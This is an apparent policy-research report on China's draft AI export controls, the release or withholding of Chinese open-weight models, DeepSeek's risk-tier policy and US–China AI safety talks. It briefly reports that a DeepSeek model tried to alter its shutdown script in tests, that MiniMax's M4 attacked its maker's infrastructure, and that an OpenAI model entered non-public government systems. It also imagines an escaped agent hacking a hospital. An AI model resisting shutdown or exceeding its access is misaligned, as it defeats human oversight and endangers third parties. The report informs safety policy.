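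Companies may apply to export restricted technologies, but no licence is available for those on the prohibited list, as the lawyer Liu Hongmei explained to Yuyuan Tantian. A developer could not avoid the ban on exporting models trained on core data by publishing the weights.

### Registration since 16 October

The registration order is in force until the revised catalogue takes effect. Before exporting any technology listed in the annex, a company has to register on MOFCOM's online system, so the draft list has some legal force even before the ministries adopt it. The order covers transfers of ownership to a foreign party, licences to use Chinese technology abroad, changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control, and anything else the ministry specifies by notice. It also covers exports that were under way on 16 October.

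Uploading weights fits the second of these situations fairly well, because developers usually publish weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, including people abroad. The registration form suits uploads less well. It asks for the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected value of the deal, but a public upload has no particular recipient and usually no price.

Companies have to judge for themselves whether they are covered. The announcement does not describe registration as a request for approval and sets no criteria for refusal. MOFCOM says the purpose is to learn what technology companies want to export, improve its management and prevent possible risks.

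On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had then released models as open source and licensed them for use abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an "approval" for global use. That is too strong, because the two companies reported what they were doing, and people abroad had long been using DeepSeek's models.

The report still shows that companies and officials treated an open release as something to register. It also suggests the process is fast, since at most six days had passed since the announcement. But Yuyuan Tantian was trying to calm fears of an "AI ban", so it would naturally choose cases that had gone smoothly. The report does not name the models, and two successful registrations do not show what MOFCOM would do about a model it did not want released.

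Registration partly closes the gap in the generative AI rules, because a developer that only publishes weights now has to report the release if the model is on the draft list. But the report goes to MOFCOM, which asks about the transfer. The procedure still does not include the CAC's questions about political content or tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Four cases

The table shows how China's export rules would treat four kinds of transfer. In the first three, the model is assumed to meet a capability test and to have been trained without sensitive data.

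| Case | Under the draft catalogue | Under the registration order |
|---|---|---|
| A company in China sells API access to customers abroad | No export of large-model technology | Probably nothing to register |
| A company uploads new weights to a public hub | Export with an automatic licence | Register first |
| A company licenses unpublished weights to one foreign firm | Export that normally needs an ordinary licence | Register first |
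| A company wants to export a model trained on core data | Ban | Registration required, but other laws may forbid the export already |

MOFCOM's answers exempt API calls, apps, websites and software sold abroad as an online service, even when the model behind them is on the restricted list. This matches the ministry's basic test as long as the weights stay in China. But a company that wants to run the model closer to its foreign customers has to send the weights abroad. If they go to the company's own cloud, the ministry considers the risk fairly easy to control and offers an automatic licence. Many firms rent computers from foreign owners instead, and it is unclear how the rules treat this arrangement. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that researchers at major Chinese laboratories are asking for guidance on this question.

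A developer that wanted to upload weights to a public hub would apply for the automatic licence, publish, and have no further export duties for that version. Its competitors abroad could download the model, sell access to it and retrain it. The draft does not limit what they do with the file, and MOFCOM could hardly enforce a limit.

Suppose a telephone company in the Gulf wants to run an unpublished Chinese model on its own servers to keep its customers' data on site. The weights would have to move abroad, and China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) counts this as local deployment, which the controls cover. The developer would need an ordinary licence and might not get one. It would not need a licence if it had already published the weights. The controls also exempt "lightweight" deployment on users' own devices. This presumably covers small models on phones and laptops, but MOFCOM does not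 define in its answers how light a model must be.

Under the draft, a developer could give a model's weights to everyone in the world with an automatic licence, but would need an ordinary licence to give them to a single telephone company. For general-purpose models, this makes more sense as industrial policy than as a security measure. A foreign company that buys unpublished technology gets something its rivals don't have, while one that downloads public weights does not. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted by Global Times, says the catalogue helps to stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that Beijing seems to prefer keeping intellectual property and research in China while selling access abroad. MOFCOM does give a security reason, warning that non-state or malicious actors might obtain technology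 for attacking critical infrastructure, but keeping dangerous models from such actors would call for the stricter rule to apply to public uploads.

A developer with a very capable general model faces fewer formal obstacles if it publishes the weights than if it sells them. There is a reasonable defence of this difference. Open models win Chinese companies users and influence abroad, which secret sales to a few customers would not, and the ministries may have judged this worth the risk. They can also use the bans on malicious-code technology and on models trained on core data for the cases that worry them most.

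The rules for a model trained on sensitive state data depend on the kind of data. If the developer used core data, the draft would ban any export, including an upload. Even API access looks doubtful, because MOFCOM's exemption for APIs mentions only models on the restricted list. If the developer used important data, the model would be restricted, and the promised automatic licence for open-sourcing would seem to apply. MOFCOM is unlikely to want such a model approved automatically, and officials might use China's separate rules on data exports to stop it. Companies will need clearer instructions on this and other points, and the lawyers told Yuyuan Tantian they were waiting for them.

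### Is the revision routine?

MOFCOM calls the revision a normal part of managing technology trade. It says that it regularly adds items to the catalogue and removes them, that the changes follow the law and international practice, and that they do not target "any specific country, region or entity", as China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) puts it in English. It also says that it will remove outdated technologies and that companies may still freely export the vast majority of AI technology. Xinhua carried the same explanation.

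MOFCOM and the science ministry have revised the catalogue several times, and they also held a public consultation before the 2023 revision. The new draft's content is less routine, with 40 additions and no deletions. In 2023 the ministries deleted 34 entries and added 4, which cut the total from 164 to 134. Duan, Lu and colleagues saw that revision as good news for Chinese internet and AI companies expanding abroad. In 2025 the ministries deleted 3 more entries, added 1 and modified 1. If each addition in the new draft becomes one entry, the catalogue will grow by about 30 percent after two revisions that made it shorter.

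Most outside coverage puts the draft in the context of rivalry with the United States. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes the controls as Beijing's latest attempt to limit transfers of tools it considers vital in that competition. Yuyuan Tantian also compares the two countries, but in China's favour. It says that Washington sorts countries into friends and enemies, whereas China applies the same objective technical measures to everyone. The reported tests support the claim about China, since they concern the data, the model and its use, and none depends on the buyer's nationality.

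The draft does favour some countries. MOFCOM promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization when the exports serve capacity building, technology sharing or joint rule-making, but it does not explain what the extra support would be. The promise makes little difference for public weights, which anyone can download, though it could matter for unpublished models that need an ordinary licence. Kenya is a founding member of the organisation and Germany is not, so a Kenyan ministry might find it easier than a German ministry to obtain the same model for a training project.

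## Which Chinese models have been released or held back, and who decided?

Since January 2025, Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their strongest models. They have also kept some models closed, and until the summer of 2026 they probably did so for commercial reasons. In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of a model because it was so good at hacking. In December, MiniMax did much the same, and DeepSeek adopted a policy under which it might never publish some of its models.

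The companies present the newer limits as their own decisions. Outsiders can only partly verify this, because a Chinese official can ask a company in a private meeting to hold a model back.

### The record since DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, made Chinese open-weight models famous in January 2025. The last column of the table gives the most likely explanation for each decision, which the company has not always stated.

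| Model and maker | Date | Weights | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, DeepSeek | January 2025 | Published | Company strategy |
| Doubao models, ByteDance | Throughout | Closed | Commerce |
| Qwen 3 Max, Alibaba | 2025 | Closed | Commerce |
| V4-Pro, DeepSeek | 2026 | Published | Company strategy |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai (Zhipu) | By July 2026 | Published | Commerce |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot | 16 July 2026 | Published on 27 July | Company strategy |
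| GLM-5.3, Z.ai (Zhipu) | 14 August 2026 | Published after a two-week delay | Delay: caution about hacking |
| MIM, MiniMax | November 2026 | Closed, with no public service either | Caution about hacking |
| M4, MiniMax | December 2026 | Promised after safety tests | Delay: mainly caution |

The published models have been getting closer to the best closed ones at hacking, the skill that worries officials most. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at it as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The skills a company gave away by publishing its best model were less dangerous in early 2025 than in the summer of 2026, which probably explains why the delays for safety began when they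 did.

### Why companies give models away

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director at the company, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that DeepSeek R1 changed the leadership's thinking by showing that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from its API and partnerships. Li added that a Chinese company could enter the American market only by giving models away, since "people just don't accept your API" there.

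Releasing model weights makes commercial sense. A bank in Chicago may refuse to send its documents to a server in Beijing, but it can run downloaded weights on its own machines. Some users of a free model will later pay its maker for a faster hosted version or technical help.

The drawback of releasing a model openly is that other companies can sell access to it without having paid to train it. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open-weight models, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) describe several ways to make money from an open model's popularity, but they are uncertain whether any will last. They also think that government support has played a substantial role, though not the only one, and that it may not continue. So the decision to release a model is not purely the company's, even if no official orders it.

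A company can also publish a model's weights but keep some of the rights. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model, including sell it. Moonshot released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 under a more restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A restrictive licence can protect a developer's income from honest competitors but would hardly stop a criminal, so this looks like a commercial precaution rather than a safety measure.

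### Doubao and Qwen 3 Max

ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. It already reaches hundreds of millions of people through its own apps, so it needs the publicity from a free model less than Z.ai does. This explanation is inferred from ByteDance's business, but it fits the facts better than official pressure, since the state encouraged companies to open their models throughout the period.

Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but sells Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports from January 2026 that the company's technical team wanted to release weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue. The disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business.

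These reports came about five months before the commerce ministry's closed meetings with Alibaba and other companies. As reported, the argument was about revenue, not hacking or what officials wanted. Alibaba still publishes smaller models. A TechNode headline of 4 December 2026 announced the opening of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which, judging by its name, has 35 billion parameters, about an eightieth as many as Kimi K3. A company can use small models to win users and charge for its largest one.

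### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios's *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

During the delay, vetted security partners helped evaluate the model. Z.ai then released the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of hacking. Z.ai also published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking tests, CyberGym and ExploitBench.

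Two weeks of early access could help some defenders, such as a security company looking for holes in its own products before attackers had the same tool. But many organisations take longer than that to install a fix, and after the two weeks anybody could download GLM-5.3 and remove any restraint its makers had trained into it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August by publicly warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are close to the best available. OpenAI sells closed models, so he also had a commercial interest.

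The evidence mostly suggests that Z.ai delayed the full release of GLM-5.3 out of its own caution. The company gained little money from the two-week delay, although publicly describing a model as dangerously good at hacking also advertises it. Official influence is harder to rule out. Reuters had named Z.ai among the companies at the commerce ministry's meetings, so its managers probably knew what worried officials. But if officials had wanted to keep GLM-5.3 from foreign users, a full release two weeks later would be surprising.

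### MiniMax's M4 and the model it kept inside

TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reports that in November MiniMax published research in which an internal model helped find attacks on experimental encryption schemes. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026), a short article on a cryptocurrency news site, names the model as MIM and says that MiniMax offers neither its weights nor an API. Qualified researchers can ask for access by email. The code for the attacks is public, so other experts can check them, but most cannot test the model.

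MiniMax stressed that the broken schemes were research and competition designs, not the standards that protect ordinary internet traffic. This may be why it felt able to publish the attack code. Money is not a good explanation for keeping MIM closed, because the company is not selling access to it.

MiniMax began selling access to M4 in early December through its API and a coding tool. The company plans to release the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). Although MiniMax's announcement places M4 at the frontier of "both Chinese and open-source models", the testing firm Artificial Analysis lists it as closed for now, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). The firm gave M4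 a score of 47 on its general index, level with Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro and far above the 19 of MiniMax's previous model.

MiniMax also restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version. It said it would provide them separately to a limited set of what Ma's report for Global Times calls "compliant domestic research institutions". CoinLab says the restricted capabilities are for cyberattacks and calls the full version a "cyber edition".

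The company had reason to be careful. In MiniMax's own tests, M4 attacked the company's infrastructure and broke modern encryption schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly reported breaks. It also found numerous serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software that companies use in live systems, and it could also patch them. MiniMax strengthened its defences afterwards.

The delay benefits MiniMax commercially, because anyone who wants to use M4 has to pay the company until it publishes the weights. If MiniMax keeps to its schedule, this advantage will last only a few weeks, and it could have had the same advantage without promising to release the weights.

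MiniMax limits the cyber edition to domestic institutions, although a company worried only about misuse could also vet a university in Singapore or London. MiniMax may find Chinese institutions easier to check. It also has a legal reason for the limit, because the draft export catalogue covers AI tools for hacking. Or an official may have asked for it. The cyber edition looks like a small private version of the tiered governance that Cheung and Wang predicted in August, but that does not show that anyone gave MiniMax an instruction.

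State media cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies registered their October releases with the commerce ministry. At 2.74 trillion parameters, M4 is also large enough that MiniMax would have to register it before uploading the weights, which would give the ministry a chance to object.

It is unclear how well the restriction will work once the model can be downloaded. If MiniMax limits attacks with filters on its own servers, the downloaded file will not include those filters. If it has trained the skills out of the model, other developers could try to train them back in. The third-party evaluators would need to test for this as well as checking how the hosted version behaves.

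### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek had reportedly studied such risks before it published anything about them. Chow's earlier *South China Morning Post* article, *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says*, cited one unnamed person who said that the company ran internal evaluations of frontier risks. Chow noted that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce the results of such evaluations.

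The new policy makes part of this work public. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (persuading or deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control (narrowly, AI escaping human direction). *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the policy works. In each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the planned channel would make the risk acceptable.

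A developer can release a model as a hosted service or as downloadable weights, and each needs its own approval. DeepSeek can filter requests on its own website, but those filters don't apply when other people run the weights themselves. It therefore has to test every model without the filters before publishing the weights.

For each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight models and with frontier models, which companies offer only through channels they control. It uses the comparison to place the new model at one of three levels.

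| Level | The model's capability in one risk area | What DeepSeek needs before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier models | An analysis of the company's red lines, strict safeguards, tests without filters and committee approval; it must also consider a release in stages |
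| L3 | At or above the frontier models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin |

A red line is a level of risk DeepSeek will not accept. At L3, the analysis must show that the risk remaining after all safeguards is below that line by some margin, and the company must record this margin internally. If the risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to the Chinese news site iFeng.

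DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Members come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. People who want to release a product may therefore sit on the committee that can block it. The policy partly addresses this by separating the teams that evaluate models from those that release them.

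DeepSeek says in the same document that it remains committed to open weights. It argues that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model and let users keep their data local. It says they also help defenders, who can run a published model inside their own networks.

The levels depend on what other companies do. This makes sense at L1, because publishing a model weaker than one already available gives an attacker little that is new. But the threshold for concern rises each time another company publishes something more dangerous. If every developer reasoned this way, the most careless one would set the standard for all of them. DeepSeek seems aware of the problem, because its assessors must record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one. The policy sets no numerical limits, so the committee must judge how much weight to give each.

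It is also unclear how often L3, the top level, will apply. AISI's result suggests that V4-Pro was some months behind the best closed models in hacking, which would probably have put it below L3 in that area. If the gap keeps shrinking, more of DeepSeek's models will reach L3.

In November Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published an assessment of V4-Pro that DeepSeek had commissioned. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, Concordia found that in some tests the model tried to alter the script meant to shut it down, and did so much more often without the provider's safeguards.

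### A model DeepSeek could host but not publish

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a new model and scores it from 0 to 100 in each area, where higher scores mean more dangerous capability. All the numbers here are invented.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier models | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 48 | 70 | 73 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 40 | 65 | 35 | L1 |
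| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 60 | 52 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 45 | 28 | L1 |

DeepSeek rates each area separately, and the new model reaches L3 because of its hacking skills. An overall ranking would make it look fairly harmless, because it averages 47 and the frontier models average 60.

DeepSeek first considers a hosted service, where filters block most requests for attacks and the company can watch for suspicious use and close accounts. With the filters on, testers complete only 4 of 100 attack tasks, none of them serious. DeepSeek judges the remaining risk acceptable and opens the service.

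It then tests the model as a download, without the filters, and testers complete 73 of the 100 tasks. Suppose the red line is that a person with little training could shut down a power company's network. The evaluators think the model probably falls below that line, but they cannot show by how much. Without a documented safety margin, DeepSeek is not allowed to publish the weights, though its customers still use the same model through the website.

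DeepSeek could retrain the model until its hacking score fell to 60. That would move the model to L2, and the company could publish it if it met the other conditions. DeepSeek could also wait. If a rival published an open model six months later that scored 75, the original model would drop to L1 for hacking, even though it was no safer than before.

### Did the companies decide for themselves?

The claim that companies set these limits themselves comes from Liu Wei, a laboratory director at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who told Ma that the tighter rules were "self-initiated" and did not mean the end of open source. Liu was commenting as an academic, and Ma does not report how MiniMax or DeepSeek reached their decisions. Global Times, a party-run newspaper, also had a reason to favor the quotation, because the same article defends Chinese open models against foreign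 critics, and voluntary limits support that defense better than government orders would.

Some evidence supports Liu's view. DeepSeek was apparently evaluating its models long before December, and MiniMax had alarming results from its own tests. The companies are also doing more now than the published rules required, since those rules do not call for tests of hacking ability.

Foreign companies and regulators may also have influenced DeepSeek's policy. Yicai's Chinese report on the policy mentions it alongside OpenAI's description of its safety measures on 18 November and Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model from November to January. DeepSeek's four risk areas closely match those in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the company may have wanted a policy that European customers and regulators would recognise.

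Other reporting suggests the limits may not have been wholly voluntary. The commerce ministry's summer meetings also covered open models, but Reuters did not give a full list of the companies present, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek and MiniMax attended. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a change in regulation might be close as models such as GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier. Chow also linked DeepSeek's internal tests to a time when Beijing was promoting awareness of frontier risks.

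It seems most likely that the companies made the recent decisions themselves, while considering what the state might do otherwise. Managers who expect officials to act after the first serious incident have good reason to set limits early, even without an order, both to avoid the incident and to influence the rules that follow. Ma mentions reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also disclosed new restrictions. The similar timing could mean that the companies all received the same quiet request, but they could equally be copying one another or responding to the same frightening test results.

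Outsiders can check whether the weights of M4 appear within weeks, under what licence, and what MiniMax publishes about the tests. If M4 stays closed and the company stops talking about it, official pressure will look more likely, although MiniMax might also have preferred the revenue. Each new DeepSeek model should come with a statement of the risks assessed and the reasons for release. But the company has not committed to publishing the full analysis behind an L3 decision, and Yicai's reporter doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety and profit conflict.

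This record includes only models that a company chose to announce, so it would not include any that officials had stopped before launch.

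## How far does China cooperate with other countries on frontier AI risk?

China often discusses frontier AI risk with other governments and has signed several international statements about it. In September 2026 it agreed with the United States to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. There is much less public evidence of exchanges that would help another country judge how dangerous a particular Chinese model is, such as sharing test results or giving access before release. Foreign testers can study many Chinese models mainly because the companies publish the weights.

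| Channel | Chinese participants named in public | What passes through it |
|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue, 2026 | Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with the trade negotiators | Views on risks and benefits; perhaps testing methods later |
| US–China incident channel | None yet | Warnings, once it works |
| AI summits since 2023 | The science ministry, a vice-premier | Joint statements |
| United Nations | Mainly diplomats | Resolutions, scientific assessments |
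| China's AI safety network | Universities and research institutes | Research and discussion |
| Published weights | Companies | The models themselves |

### The dialogue with the United States

The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They had held such talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was US president. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other agencies.

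Trade officials have led the new talks. On 20 September in Manhattan, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported the next day that Beijing had not said whether it would accept, and that the discussion did not cover chip export controls. On 24 September MOFCOM's spokesperson said the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during an eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue was presumably the first under the trade mechanism, given the Geneva meeting. In Wallstreetcn's Chinese text of the briefing, the spokesperson names He Lifeng and Bessent as the leads.

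Xi was in Washington on a state visit that week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The governments announced this in almost identical sentences, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI, while China's State Council kept "AI". The talks are not limited to machines far cleverer than people, despite the American name. China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

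Most of what is known about the agenda comes from Bessent. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary does not list these topics. Foreign minister Wang Yi said more generally that the two sides had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent "the misuse and abuse of AI" (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026).

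Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded less hopeful than Bessent on the same day. He said that officials had talked at a technical level and that each side had heard the other's perspective, but that there was nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). His description is closer to the public record so far. Bessent hoped to discuss pre-release testing, but neither government has described an exchange of results.

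The September session is the only one with a clear public record. The November round still had no separate date a week before the end of the trade truce's autumn diplomacy. Xi and Trump did meet for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks both countries to communicate more on AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. But the leaders also had to cover trade, Taiwan, drugs and online fraud, so the meeting was hardly a working session on testing models.

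### What would count as an incident?

The incident channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on. If an AI agent at a Chinese laboratory escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's network, the hospital's security staff would see an intrusion from China, and officials in Washington might take it for an attack by Chinese intelligence. A prompt call from Beijing could stop them from retaliating.

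For China to alert the United States to an AI incident, the laboratory has to tell the Chinese government quickly, the government has to judge the incident serious enough to report, and someone has to contact the United States. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would qualify as an incident or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

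Real cases would already be hard to classify. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during a training exercise in June, and it reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. The US government might reasonably see this as a matter for Australia, but the Chinese government might want to know because the next target could be Chinese.

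No Chinese security body appears in the announcements, although these bodies would probably have the relevant information. They may take part without publicity. But the Ministry of State Security in particular might hesitate to admit to the US government that a Chinese system had failed, given its minister's warning about American models.

### Human control of weapons

The clearest earlier understanding came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, without inspections or a definition of human control. It left each side free to use AI for early warning or intelligence, where its output could still mislead the person making the decision.

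Bessent described a much broader agreement after the Shenzhen meeting. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the same interview he speaks only of "major" military operations. That narrower wording would not cover a single shot by a missile-defence system that picks its own targets, even though each shot is a military decision.

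Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control and does not mention military decisions. Xi may well have agreed to more than Xinhua reported, but until a Chinese official confirms Bessent's version, it is weaker evidence of China's position than the 2024 statement, which both governments published.

### Summits, the United Nations and the safety network

China has taken part in the international AI summits from the start. A vice-minister of science and technology attended the first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and China signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. Zhipu, a Chinese company, joined OpenAI and Google there in signing voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks and hold back any model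 whose severe risks they could not keep below a set threshold. A vice-premier represented Xi at the Paris summit in February 2025, and China signed the closing statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

At the United Nations, China has put more effort into access to AI than into frontier risk. Its main initiative was a 2024 General Assembly resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. It also supported the Assembly's 2025 decision to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular global dialogue on governing AI. The panel can assess published evidence on risk, but its remit excludes military uses. The new World AI Cooperation Organization may also discuss risk.

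Technical contact with other countries mostly runs through the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in early 2025. It is China's counterpart to the government institutes that test frontier models in Britain, the United States and several other countries. Unlike them, it is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Its researchers can compare methods and write papers with foreign colleagues. China does not belong to the international network that the government institutes founded in November 2024, whose members have tested models together.

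This exclusion has not kept foreign governments from learning about Chinese models. Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without the Chinese government's help because anyone can download the weights. China has no equivalent access to the strongest closed American models. If Chinese companies start to withhold their most dangerous models, as DeepSeek's new policy allows, foreign testers will lose their best source of information, and formal exchanges of test results will matter more.

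### Should a pause include China?

On 6 December 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that American companies should pause AI development only as part of a global move that included China. Ma reports the remark, citing Reuters.

The case for this condition is fairly strong. If American laboratories stopped for a year and Chinese ones carried on at the same speed, the gap of four to seven months that the British institute found in hacking would close in about half a year. The pause would delay the dangerous capability only a little, and Chinese companies might then publish the weights, which nobody could recall.

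This argument is weakest in its assumption about speed. Many American critics believe that Chinese companies have caught up partly by copying American models. If so, a pause in America would slow the Chinese companies too, because they would have no newer American models to copy. A short American pause could also be worthwhile in itself if the laboratories used the time to make their systems safer.

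Global Times has published scholars' criticism of Amodei's position and related commentaries, one of them headlined "about self-interest, not safety". Liu Wei, the laboratory director who also defended the companies' new release limits, told the paper that Amodei's position "instrumentalizes" security and applies zero-sum logic to a risk that all of humanity faces. Another expert in the article, surnamed Zhang, agreed that people should take AI risks seriously but objected to using "security" to justify technological blockades and protect a dominant position.

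The strongest Chinese argument against a pause is that it would keep the United States ahead. China would give up its chance to catch up, and the American advantage in chips would remain. On 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met, the United States tightened its chip restrictions again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Four days later, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials can therefore quote the American government when they say it wants to stay ahead.

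The United States is also an obstacle to a joint slowdown. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week later, The Star published an article titled *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The Global Times article does not answer Amodei very directly. Ma presents his remark as an example of hype about the risks of open-source models, but the quoted remark is about a pause and does not mention open source. A global pause would also stop Anthropic, which had already postponed training its next model, so pure self-interest is a less convincing explanation for the remark. However, a company that sells closed models does have something to gain from limits on open competitors.

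Commentaries in Global Times and the academics it quotes do not set government policy. Official language on the dialogue has been warmer, as in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), published two days after the agreement was announced. Xi's insistence on giving development and security equal weight suggests that Beijing would resist a general halt. But he could accept narrower limits, for example on systems that act without human control, without contradicting anything he has said.

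### The accusation of copying

American companies say some of their Chinese competitors trained models on stolen answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* sets out the American complaint in detail. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, with MiniMax responsible for more than 13 million of them. When Anthropic closed accounts, others replaced them within hours. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions.

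If these accounts are accurate, the companies did much more than learn from a competitor's public product. Distillation also raises a safety concern because it can pass on a model's skills without its safeguards, and if the copier then publishes the weights, anyone can use those skills.

A Chinese company could reply that its accusers are competitors, and that American laboratories trained their own models on huge amounts of material scraped from the internet. Just Security raises the second objection itself. It concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model, so the accusation does not show that Chinese success rests mainly on copying. These points about hypocrisy and the size of the effect are reasonable, but they do not explain the fraudulent accounts.

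Chinese officials have usually answered American restrictions with broader objections. For example, Xi objected to stretching national security too far, and Wang Lihong complained about fabricated test reports. Neither objection addresses the evidence about the accounts.

### Can a state want both?

A state can share information about danger while withholding technology, without contradicting itself. The United States and the Soviet Union kept a crisis hotline during the Cold War while the West restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. The US government now takes the same approach to AI. It left chip controls out of the September talks, and Bessent says that competition does not affect the understanding on military AI. A proposal in Just Security would have the US government blacklist DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax but exempt dialogues on AI safety and risk.

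The two aims conflict when the information is technical. A warning that an AI agent has escaped reveals little, but a full account of how it escaped could help the other side build a better hacking tool. Under China's draft export catalogue, a laboratory might need a licence to show American testers how its AI finds software flaws. It could more easily let them query the model through an API, because the draft exempts API access. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details.

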